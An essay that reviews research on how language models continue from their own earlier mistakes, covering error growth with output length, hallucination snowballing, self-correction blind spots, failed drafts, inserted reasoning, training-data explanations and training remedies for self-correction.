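In *LongProc*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence that length alone can hurt performance. They gave 23 models detailed procedures to follow, with outputs of up to about 8,000 tokens. In one task, the prompt lists connections between cities, with exactly one route out of each city, and the model writes out the journey from one city to another. In another, the model tracks where a story character believes an object is.

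For these two tasks, Ye and colleagues divided the correct output into quarters, gave the model the correct text up to the start of a quarter, and let it continue from there. Accuracy was lower in the later quarters. This amounts to history injection with an error rate of zero, so mistakes in earlier quarters can't have caused the decline. Mistakes within a quarter might still lead to others, but that could happen equally in every quarter. Ye and colleagues didn't plant any mistakes, so their test can't show how much further a faulty history would have lowered accuracy.

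A comparison of complete outputs is harder to interpret. If the risk of a mistake per token were constant, a model that got 98% of 500-token journeys exactly right would get about 92% of 2,000-token journeys exactly right. The table shows the actual success rates and, in brackets, the rates we would expect from the results on the shortest journeys if the risk were constant.

| Model | About 500 tokens | About 2,000 tokens | About 5,800 tokens |
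|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 77% (92%) | 34% (79%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 96% (89%) | 81% (70%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-3-70B | 95% | 90% (81%) | 31% (55%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 1% (24%) | 0% (2%) |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did worse than expected if the risk of error were constant, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better. R1-Distill-Llama-3-70B, a reasoning model, did better at the middle length and worse at the longest. So error rates don't always rise with length, even on this one task.

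Some of these differences may be chance. GPT-4o failed on two of 100 short journeys, but its true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 7%. A 7% rate would predict success rates of 75% and 43% on the longer journeys, not far from what happened. The list of connections also grew with the longer journeys, from about 1,200 tokens to 12,000. The model had to search through more cities at every step, so even a clear rise in the error rate wouldn't show that earlier mistakes had caused it.

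The results for stories are different. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another language model to find contradictions, such as a hospital patient with two different names. The number of contradictions grew roughly in line with length, as we would expect if each stretch of text carried the same risk and earlier mistakes didn't matter. The best models made few contradictions, averaging 0.09 per story for GPT-5 with reasoning and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

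But the data don't rule out the number of errors growing faster than length. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.973 between length and number of errors for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If stories were spread evenly from very short to very long, an error count that grew with the square of length would also have a correlation of about 0.97 with length.

In stories, a rising rate of contradictions wouldn't prove self-conditioning either. Each new statement can contradict any earlier one, so a story twice as long has about four times as many pairs of statements that could conflict. Contradictions might therefore become more frequent just because there are more facts to stay consistent with.

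The positions of the contradictions may be more informative, as most appeared between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. If each contradiction made the next more likely, we might expect more of them towards the end. This is evidence against strong self-conditioning in stories, but it is weak because the model used to find contradictions missed many of them. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, it found 55%, while two professional writers found only 17%. If the model missed a larger share of errors in long stories or in their later parts, the growth in contradictions would have looked slower than it was.

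In two Qwen3 models, passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, so the models were less certain what to write there. Those passages may have been harder to write, or an earlier contradiction may have caused the uncertainty, for instance if the story had already given a character two different ages and the model had to mention the age again. One could test this by correcting the first contradiction in a story, having the model write the rest many times, and comparing the results with continuations of the uncorrected version.

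## Can a model recognise its mistake, and does that free it from the mistake?

A model may build on a mistake because it can't tell that anything is wrong, but that isn't the only reason. Some models continue from mistakes that they can identify when asked, and some go wrong again even after rejecting a faulty attempt. Better checking may therefore not be enough to stop a model from building on its mistakes.

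### Claims that a model can refute

In 2023, GPT-4 received the question of whether 9,791 is a prime number, which it is. It answered no and explained that 9,791 is 13 × 751. In a new conversation, GPT-4 said correctly that 9,791 is not divisible by 13, and not by 751 either. (13 × 751 is 9,763.)

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected many such cases. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. They chose questions for which a model would have to support a wrong answer with a false claim about a factor, a senator or a flight. They then put each false claim to the same model in a new conversation.

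ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 60% of the questions and GPT-4 to 83%. On average across the three kinds of question, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. (One of the percentages behind ChatGPT's average doesn't match the published counts, which give about 66%.) ChatGPT recognised 97% of its false claims about flights but only 37% of those about factors.

Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing and trace it to the first word of the answer. Over 95% of the answers began with "yes" or "no", so the models had to decide before writing any working. A model does only a limited amount of computation per token, probably too little to test a large number for factors, so the first word was often a guess that the rest of the answer then had to fit.

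Once a model has said "No, 9,791 is not prime", any factorisation it gives will be false, so it can avoid a second false statement only by stopping or taking back the first. GPT-4 rarely took back its first answer. The recognition rates should also be read with caution, because every claim in the test was false and a model that always said no would have scored 100%. The models didn't always say no; GPT-4, for example, correctly confirmed that a senator it had named represented New Hampshire before denying that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. But testing a matching set of true claims would have shown how much a tendency to say no contributed to the rates.

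Asking the models to think step by step reduced the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong, and it could refute its own false claim in 55 of them. So reasoning before answering prevented most of the first mistakes, but it didn't help much once a mistake was in the text. These error rates are for models from 2023 and don't apply to current models that reason at length before answering, because those models seldom have to guess with the first word.

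### The same error in someone else's message

GPT-4's two conversations contained different questions, and checking whether 13 divides a number is much easier than determining whether it is prime. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) kept the question and the error the same and changed only who appeared to have written the error. In the simplest example, which asks for 1 + 1, the model corrects "The answer is 3" when the words are in the user's message, but when they begin its own reply, it ends the reply there.

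The test uses 286 trivial questions with simple slips, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 planted an error, and 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes from model-written solutions. Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot would be 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the model can correct the same error when it comes from a user.

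Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without the word and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% when thinking was on. "Wait" doesn't reveal what the error is, or even that there is one, so the models must have been able to find it themselves. Tsui links the gap to training data, where ordinary chat answers almost never contain a correction.

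Perhaps the models left their own mistakes uncorrected because they stopped where answers usually stop. A reply that already contains an answer looks finished, while a user's message still needs a reply. Adding "Wait" keeps the reply from ending there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation, because the two always change together. The same problem arises with GPT-3.5, which was misled by a run of wrong answers to easy questions when they carried its own label, but hardly at all when they carried the system's label.

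The label has a measurable effect inside the model. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui averaged the difference in the models' internal numbers between the two conditions, much as Karvonen did for chess skill. Subtracting this difference while the model processed an error in its own reply made it correct more errors. The difference measured on one set of problems also worked on others. "Wait" barely changed the internal numbers in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

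The blind spot is weak evidence of how often models miss mistakes they make naturally. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Models recognised false factors and flights far more often, but in that study they had to check one isolated claim, which the researchers had chosen to be easy to check. In Tsui's test they had to find the fault in a whole answer. The errors they missed both times may be ones they didn't know how to correct, or ones they could have found if asked a more specific question.

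### Starting again with a failed attempt in view

People who use models for hard problems often show them an earlier attempt and ask for a better one. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that a failed attempt pulls the next one towards similar errors, an effect they call "contextual drag". This happens even though the model writes a new reply with clear instructions to check the old one, which should avoid the problem of the finished answer.

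Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of problems from mathematics competitions, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a set of questions about short programs, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. Very poor drafts might have confused the models for uninteresting reasons, so they took the drafts from good models. For each task, they ran eight open models on every problem and chose the three with the highest scores. They kept only the problems that these three had solved at least twice and failed at least twice, and used the failed solutions as drafts. They removed the private reasoning from the drafts and left the written solutions.

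Each model then attempted the problems 16 times with no draft, with one failed draft and with two. Its instructions were to check each draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and then write a complete solution. The prompt also contained the full problem, so the model could ignore the drafts.

On ten problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one failed draft reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one correct answer out of 160. Most open models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points on these problems.

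GPT-5's score fell by about 6 points on the 2025 AIME and on a 2025 tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, but rose by a point on the 2024 tournament. The test included only 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, so a 6-point loss there is less than one problem's worth of answers. That makes it hard to tell whether GPT-5 has a small general weakness or had trouble with one or two particular drafts. Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on competition mathematics because of the cost.

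Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the extra text doesn't explain the losses. Adding more failed drafts usually lowered accuracy further. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Qwen3-32B scored 70.6% with no draft, 40.5% with one failed draft and 22.0% with two, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### How similar are the new errors to the old ones?

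A lower score could mean that the draft distracted the model in some general way. To see whether the model was following the draft, Cheng and colleagues needed to measure how similar two solutions were, which they could do with the Game of 24. In this game, the player makes 24 from four given whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once.

The numbers 2, 3, 4 and 12 can make 24 as (12 ÷ 3 + 2) × 4 or as 12 × 2 × (4 − 3). Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of points that must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one tree into the other. If a failed draft is (12 ÷ 3 − 2) × 4, which equals 8, its distance from the first solution is 1, because only the minus has to change to a plus. It is farther from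 the second solution, because the numbers are in different places.

The models' expressions were closer to the failed draft when they had seen it than when they started from scratch. The prompt allowed them to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the difference remained when Cheng and colleagues removed that permission.

A new attempt can be close to the draft and still be right. In the example, a model that repairs the draft by changing one sign gets the right answer with the smallest possible distance. The comparison also pools right and wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 78% of the puzzles with no draft and 42% with one, so more of its answers with a draft were wrong, and wrong answers to the same puzzle may tend to resemble each other anyway. The distances show that the draft influenced the form of the new attempt, but the evidence that this influence did harm is the fall in accuracy.

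### Rejecting the draft

Some of the damage must come from models failing to recognise that a draft is wrong and adopting its answer. Cheng and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. In one condition, they stated several times in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. In a separate analysis of the unlabelled drafts, they kept only the attempts in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. The table gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems.

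| Model | No draft | Failed draft | Failed draft, labelled as wrong | Failed draft, rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% | 76.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

The label helped Nvidia's Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B, but none of them scored as well as it had without a draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it, both here and on the other three sets of competition problems. It's unclear why, but the labelled prompt still included an instruction to search the draft for the error, and the model might have done better working on the problem instead.

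The last column favours the models, because a model that finds the error in a draft has probably understood the problem. This makes the gains by the Nemotron models hard to interpret. It also makes the GPT-OSS-20B results stronger evidence that a model can recognise a mistake and still be influenced by it, since that model got only 28.5% right even in the attempts where it had correctly rejected the draft.

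Labels had a very different effect on other tasks. In the Game of 24, the label raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to its 78.3% without a draft, so most of the harm there seems to have come from trusting the draft. On MMLU-Redux, Nemotron-32B scored 80.3% with a labelled draft and 67.2% with none, which may be because the label rules out one of the options. The label also rules out an option on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, yet the models scored slightly to considerably lower there with a labelled draft than with none.

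Telling the model to check the draft wasn't a reliable defence either. GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.5% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT problems with that instruction and 53.0% without it, but Nemotron-32B scored 49.4% on GPQA with it and 39.4% without it.

### Repeated refinement and two partial remedies

These losses matter for systems that have a model repeatedly try to improve its own answer. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop where each answer became the draft for the next. Its accuracy gradually fell, whereas majority voting among independent answers raised accuracy.

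Failure to repair wrong answers can't cause such a fall by itself. A model that starts with 50 right answers out of 100, then repairs 5 wrong ones and spoils 2 right ones, ends the round with 53. The total falls only if the model spoils more answers than it repairs, so GPT-OSS-20B must also have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Contextual drag can explain why it repaired so few, but not why it abandoned answers that were already right.

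One remedy is for the model to revise or filter the draft before using it. To filter, it writes a general strategy without looking at the draft, then keeps only the draft's steps that seem correct and useful. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 20.5% with the original failed draft, 62.2% with a revised draft, 45.8% with a filtered draft and 58.6% with no draft. On GPQA, the corresponding scores were 16.9%, 33.3%, 43.7% and 47.0%.

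Both methods at least double the computation. Revising also gives the model another attempt at the problem. If it scores higher than it does without a draft, that doesn't show that the draft helped, because two fresh attempts might have done as well.

The other remedy is training. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 examples with failed drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. In the examples with failed drafts, the model finds an error and then solves the problem as if it had never seen the draft. In the others, it confirms the draft and reuses the answer. Training raised accuracy with a failed draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 points, to 20.7%, on AIME 2025. Both scores were below the 51.9% that the original model scored without a draft. Training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

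A user who knows that an attempt has failed can delete it, which takes less work than either remedy and is equivalent to the condition with no draft. Adnan and Kuhn's restarts did this for faulty programs and usually helped. But most users don't know which attempts to delete.

### Wrong turns inside the reasoning

In these tests the models could start their reasoning afresh after reading the draft, but a model that goes wrong partway through its reasoning doesn't get a fresh start. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* by writing the beginning of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Their main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

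One question describes a polynomial p of degree 5, with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for the whole numbers from 2 to 7, and asks for p(8). The correct answer is 3/56. Yang and colleagues inserted four kinds of unhelpful reasoning:

- empty phrases about working step by step;
- reasoning about an unrelated question, such as what plants produce by photosynthesis;
- reasoning about a similar question, such as the value of p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3;
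- a faulty solution to the right question, which ends with p(8) = 1/9.

The models also judged, as outside readers, whether each of the same passages was helpful. The larger models identified reasoning about an unrelated question almost perfectly. All the models were poor at spotting faulty solutions, and misjudged them much more often than they gave wrong answers when solving the questions themselves.

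Being able to recognise unhelpful reasoning didn't enable the models to recover from it. Accuracy fell with every kind of inserted reasoning, by as much as 92% of its original level. Reasoning about an unrelated question was among the most harmful kinds, although the models identified it easily. The drop is less surprising for faulty solutions, because the models often couldn't identify those even outside their own reasoning.

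Larger models were not more robust to inserted text. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of a passage about an unrelated question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after these short passages. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the unrelated question. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but it only rechecked details of the reasoning and didn't recognise that it was answering the wrong question. When it succeeded, it usually went back to the original question or worked it out again in its final response.

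The same limit appeared when the researchers added "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points after faulty solutions and after complete passages about a similar question, but it reached at most about half of what the models scored without any insertion. Instructing the models to find and correct mistakes had almost no effect.

This is compatible with Tsui's finding of little or no blind spot in reasoning models, including two of the same DeepSeek models. The blind spot is a ratio that compares how often a model recovers from its own errors with how often it recovers from errors in the user's message, so a model can have no blind spot and still often fail to recover from either. On the hardest set of problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 48.9% of the time after an error in its own reply and 49.1% after one in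 the user's message. Its blind spot was practically zero, yet it failed on about half the problems.

The inserted passages differ from the mistakes models usually make. A model answering a question about polynomials is unlikely to start thinking about photosynthesis, and the faulty solutions came from a smaller model chosen because it made many errors. These tests show that a model can identify bad reasoning and still be unable to abandon it, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

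### Why did wrong totals do no harm?

These findings seem to conflict with the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where Qwen3 models with thinking on were as accurate after 100 wrong totals as after 100 correct ones. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a single failed draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 by about 24 points. Both experiments used Qwen3 models with thinking on, so a difference in thinking mode or model family can't explain the conflict.

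The mistakes left different things in the context. In the running-total task, only the wrong numbers remained, which gave the model no method to imitate. A failed draft contains a whole line of argument, plausible enough to have misled the strong model that wrote it. With inserted reasoning, the model also has to continue from the middle of the argument instead of starting again.

| Experiment | What the model saw of the mistake | Task | Effect on thinking models |
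|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | A list of wrong totals | Adding one more number | None found |
| Cheng and colleagues | A complete failed solution | Problems that good models sometimes fail | From almost none to a loss of two thirds or more |
| Yang and colleagues | The start, or all, of its own current reasoning | Questions in mathematics, science and programming | Losses for every kind of insertion, often large |

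The tasks also differed in difficulty. A thinking model that adds up the numbers again gets a reliable answer of its own. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose problems that good models solve only some of the time, so a model's own attempt is a less reliable check on a fluent wrong solution.

Being able to see the original problem isn't enough to protect a model from an earlier mistake. The wrong totals did no harm when the words and their values were still in the conversation, but the failed drafts and inserted reasoning did harm even though the original problem was always there. Access to the original material is probably still necessary for protection, since a model can't redo the sum once the words are gone.

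The most likely explanation is that thinking protects a model when it leads to a fresh and reliable solution, but helps much less when a fresh solution is uncertain or when the thinking itself begins with the mistake. This explanation fits all three experiments, but researchers have tested only parts of it.

The best-tested claim is that the content of the context affects how well the model does. Correct drafts helped where failed ones hurt, and filtering out bad steps recovered much of the loss. But none of these experiments tested a thinking model on the same problem with only a wrong answer and then with a full wrong solution.

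The evidence on whether a draft does more harm on harder tasks is mixed, and it comes only from comparing different tasks. Without a draft, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89% on the questions about programs, 66% on AIME 2024 and 49% on the 2024 Harvard–MIT problems. With a draft, it lost 9% of its original accuracy on the program questions and 34% on AIME, but only 18% on the Harvard–MIT problems, which were the hardest for it. A proper test would keep the form of the draft the same and change only the difficulty, for instance by using longer and longer sums.

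None of the experiments here tested a thinking model that had to rely on its own earlier answer. Models often have to do this in long tasks, because their own notes may be the only record of which files they have changed or what a customer said an hour ago.

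## What in the training explains the behaviour?

Models often continue from mistakes that they can identify when asked, so ignorance can't be the only cause. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Published text may contain too few corrections to learn from. An error may lead a model to predict the text of a careless author. Or the training objective may reward agreement with the earlier text, even when that text is false. These explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about which mistakes will spread and what training would stop them.

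### Missing corrections

People who notice an error while writing an article usually delete it, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*. A model trained on finished text therefore gets few examples of mistakes being corrected.

In *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, Razied blamed drift on this gap in the data rather than on generating one token at a time. He thought a model that had read many examples of models going wrong and recovering would correct small deviations at once and stay coherent for a long time. But he considered such a dataset "unlikely to ever exist". People would have to insert passages by a language model into every physics book and write the corrections, and the dataset would need to be many times larger than the internet because a model can go wrong in so many ways. Rotatingpaguro replied that the data would only have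 to cover small deviations, since a model that repairs those never reaches the large ones, but admitted that even this amount seemed daunting.

If Razied is right, models should have the most trouble with text where "thinking is not done in public". Forum posts often include the writer's slips and retractions, so a model might write them coherently at any length. Scientific papers should be much harder, because researchers remove their false starts before publication. Grammar should be easiest, because the web contains nearly every grammatical mistake people make, followed by correct text. A direct test would be hard to interpret, because papers are also harder to write than forum posts for other reasons.

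Tsui counted words and phrases that can signal a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in datasets used to train models to answer questions. In chat datasets such as OpenAssistant, the median example contained none. In OpenThoughts3, which consists of text generated by reasoning models, the median was 170. Some of this difference must come from length, because the count is per example and written reasoning is much longer than a chat answer. "However" also doesn't always introduce a correction. The count leaves out ordinary web text, which Razied was writing about.

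Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The model's blind spot for its own errors shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting. On the hardest problems, however, it reached the right answer only 23% of the time after an error in its own reply.

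The earlier training data must contain some corrections. Adding "Wait" makes many models correct an error without further training, which would be surprising if they had never read a correction that began that way. A more plausible explanation is that models learn how to correct mistakes from web text, but learn from polished chat answers not to correct their own.

### Inferring a careless author

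The lack of corrections in the training text explains why a model leaves a mistake in place, but not why it then makes new, unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 was more likely to get a question wrong, such as one about the colour of apples, after a series of wrong answers to unrelated questions. One possible reason is that the model estimates how reliable the author is.

Suppose nine writers out of ten are careful and get 1% of their statements wrong, while the tenth is careless and gets 30% wrong. A reader who knows nothing about the author should expect an error rate of 3.9%. If the first statement is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

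P(careless | error) = (0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%.

The expected error rate for the next statement is then about 23%. If the same error comes after ten correct statements, the expected rate is 3.7%, slightly lower than at the start. On this account, many earlier errors should make further errors much more likely, but a single error after a long correct passage should have little effect.

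To predict human writing well, a model has to infer the author's skill as well as the task, which is a form of in-context learning. This would explain why Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and why adjusting Chess-GPT's internal estimate of skill, as Karvonen did, made it play better after random moves. The inference goes wrong when the model wrote the text itself, because a mistake caused by random sampling isn't evidence of the author's ability.

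A similar inference can affect how a model plans. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and anything else loses. If a model learns from random players and then imitates a winner, it starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Most random players who start with a diamond choose a heart later and lose, and the model's first choice allows for those mistakes even though the model would not make them itself.

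### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

With the careless author, the model infers a person's ability. It may also infer what a person knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens a box, and a model learns from many records of such choices. The records show that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, but they leave out what the expert knew.

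The model can predict the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it gives the prize a probability of 1. But if the model itself has to choose and picks box 1 at random, it again gives the prize a probability of 1, although the correct figure is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence of knowledge that only the expert had.

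Such a delusion can survive evidence against it. Another of their examples has five slot machines, which I'll number here from 1 to 5.

 

The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving every machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it learns only from the loss, the chance that machine 3 is the best falls to

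(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 8%.

If it also counts its own choice as though the expert had made it, the chance becomes

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%.

After losing, the model is more confident in machine 3 than it was before playing. In one simulation, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. Two of the three simulations settled on a wrong machine. When the researchers stopped the model from treating its own choices as evidence, it ended up mostly playing machine 1 in all three.

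The information hidden from a language model is whatever the writer knew. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose the guess has a 40% chance of being right, but people who name the author of a paper are right 95% of the time. A model that treats its guess as a person's statement will continue as though Maxwell were 95% likely to be the author.

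More data of the same kind can't fix this, because the model already predicts the experts correctly. The model needs some way to treat its own words as choices instead of observations. The effect may often be small in practice, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, for example, the author's name is no longer hidden.

### Consistency with the text so far

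The remaining explanation is that the training objective does not measure truth. Sentences in published text mostly agree with the ones before them, so a continuation that agrees with a false statement will often be more probable than one that contradicts it. GPT-4's false factors of 9,791 are an example of such a continuation.

Consistency explains errors that follow from the first one, but not unrelated errors, unless it includes keeping up a pattern of wrong answers. In that case, it is hard to distinguish from inference about the author. The training objective also doesn't explain the behaviour without the data, because the same loss would reward the model for correcting mistakes if corrections usually followed them in the training text.

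| Explanation | Later errors it predicts | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing corrections | The mistake stays, and whatever depends on it goes wrong | Examples of mistakes with repairs |
| Inference about the author | New errors, even unrelated ones, and confident elaboration of guesses | Evidence that the author is reliable, or training on the model's own actions |
| Consistency | Errors that follow from the first one | Rewards for correct final answers |

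The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues favours the explanation that a model infers from earlier mistakes that the author is error-prone, and continues accordingly. Their measure of accuracy doesn't penalise a model for carrying a wrong total forward, so consistency with that total can't explain why accuracy fell. The explanation could still hold even though telling GPT-3.5 that it was extremely intelligent didn't help, because that claim is weak evidence of ability compared with ten wrong answers in a row.

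Two of the explanations fit the blind spot. A user's error is weak evidence of how reliable the assistant is, and chat data teaches assistants to correct users more often than themselves. Consistency alone doesn't predict that the same error will have different effects depending on who seems to have written it, but it does predict the false factors. All three mechanisms probably occur, in proportions that vary by task.

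### Adding corrections from the start

Ye and colleagues tested what happens when the training text does contain mistakes and corrections. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. In one problem, the number of daypacks in each film studio depends on the number of film studios, so the model has to calculate the number of studios first. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity they couldn't calculate yet.

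Many of these mistakes could already be detected inside models trained only on correct solutions. In about 60% of cases where a model had just named a wrong quantity, a probe of its internal numbers showed that the quantity couldn't be calculated yet. Whenever the probe indicated a mistake, Ye and colleagues sent the model back to the end of the previous sentence, but this raised accuracy only slightly.

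They then put mistakes into the training data. At the start of each sentence of a solution, a program inserted a wrong quantity with a set probability, followed by a special token meaning "go back", and then the correct step. The models trained on the same number of tokens as before, and therefore on fewer problems. The table shows accuracy on problems with 23 operations, whereas the training problems had at most 15.

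| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78% |
| Correct solutions only, sent back when the probe signals a mistake | 80% |
| Mistakes with corrections, inserted with 20% probability | 92% |
| Mistakes with corrections, inserted with 50% probability | 94% |
| Correct solutions, then LoRA training on corrections | 63–79% |
| Correct solutions, then full training on corrections | 88% |

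If every operation carried the same risk, an increase from 78% to 94% would mean that uncorrected errors fell from about 1.1% to 0.3% per operation. The models didn't learn to insert mistakes themselves. With a 20% insertion rate, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the most likely next step in the data was still a correct one. Training used ordinary next-token prediction throughout, so that objective alone doesn't prevent a model from learning to correct itself.

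Adding the corrections later worked much less well. LoRA training gave little or no improvement, and the smallest versions made the models worse. Training all the model's parameters helped, but used as much text as the original training. Ye and colleagues suggest that detecting a mistake is easy, but correcting it requires the model to revise its internal calculations and find another solution.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, where LoRA and a few thousand examples were enough to remove most of the blind spot. But Llama 3.1 had already been trained on a huge variety of text, probably including many corrections, while the small models had been trained only on correct solutions. LoRA may bring out an ability a model already has, but not create it. The two experiments also used different measures, since Tsui checked whether the model repaired planted errors, while Ye and colleagues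 measured accuracy on whole problems.

The synthetic mistakes were easy to undo because the correction came immediately after the wrong quantity, before the model had calculated anything from it. A model might learn from this to correct a mistake immediately without learning to abandon a false assumption three pages later.

### Learning from recorded corrections

Training on others' mistakes may not prepare a model to handle its own. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its first solution might contain an error, but not whether it did. The table shows accuracy on both attempts, and the share of all problems where the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

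| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections by the model | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

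Training on recorded corrections failed in two ways. Sometimes the model learned to leave its answer unchanged, which avoids spoiling right answers but doesn't fix wrong ones. In other cases, it got better at correcting the recorded mistakes but worse at correcting its new mistakes, which no longer resembled the recorded ones because training had changed the model.

A programming test showed the same difference. Training on pairs of wrong and right programs raised a model's success rate at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model tried to correct its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

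Kumar and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on answers that the model wrote during training. In the first stage, they rewarded correct second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model, so that it couldn't succeed just by improving its first answer. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second,

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

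where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, a right second answer earns 3 points after a wrong first answer and 1 point after a right one. Changing a right answer to a wrong one costs 2 points. The bonus might seem to encourage a deliberately wrong first answer, but first-attempt accuracy rose.

Training improved the net change in accuracy between attempts by 15.6 percentage points, of which 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. Even after training, the model repaired just 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from about 10%. The repair rate rose more in programming, where a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired about 32% of its failed programs, compared with 17% for the untrained model.

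Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach a model to correct its mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only single attempts, the model's first answers were right 61.8% of the time and its second answers 59.4%. Rewarding the final answer may help thinking models more, because they can make and repair a mistake before answering, and the reward then favours reasoning that includes such repairs.

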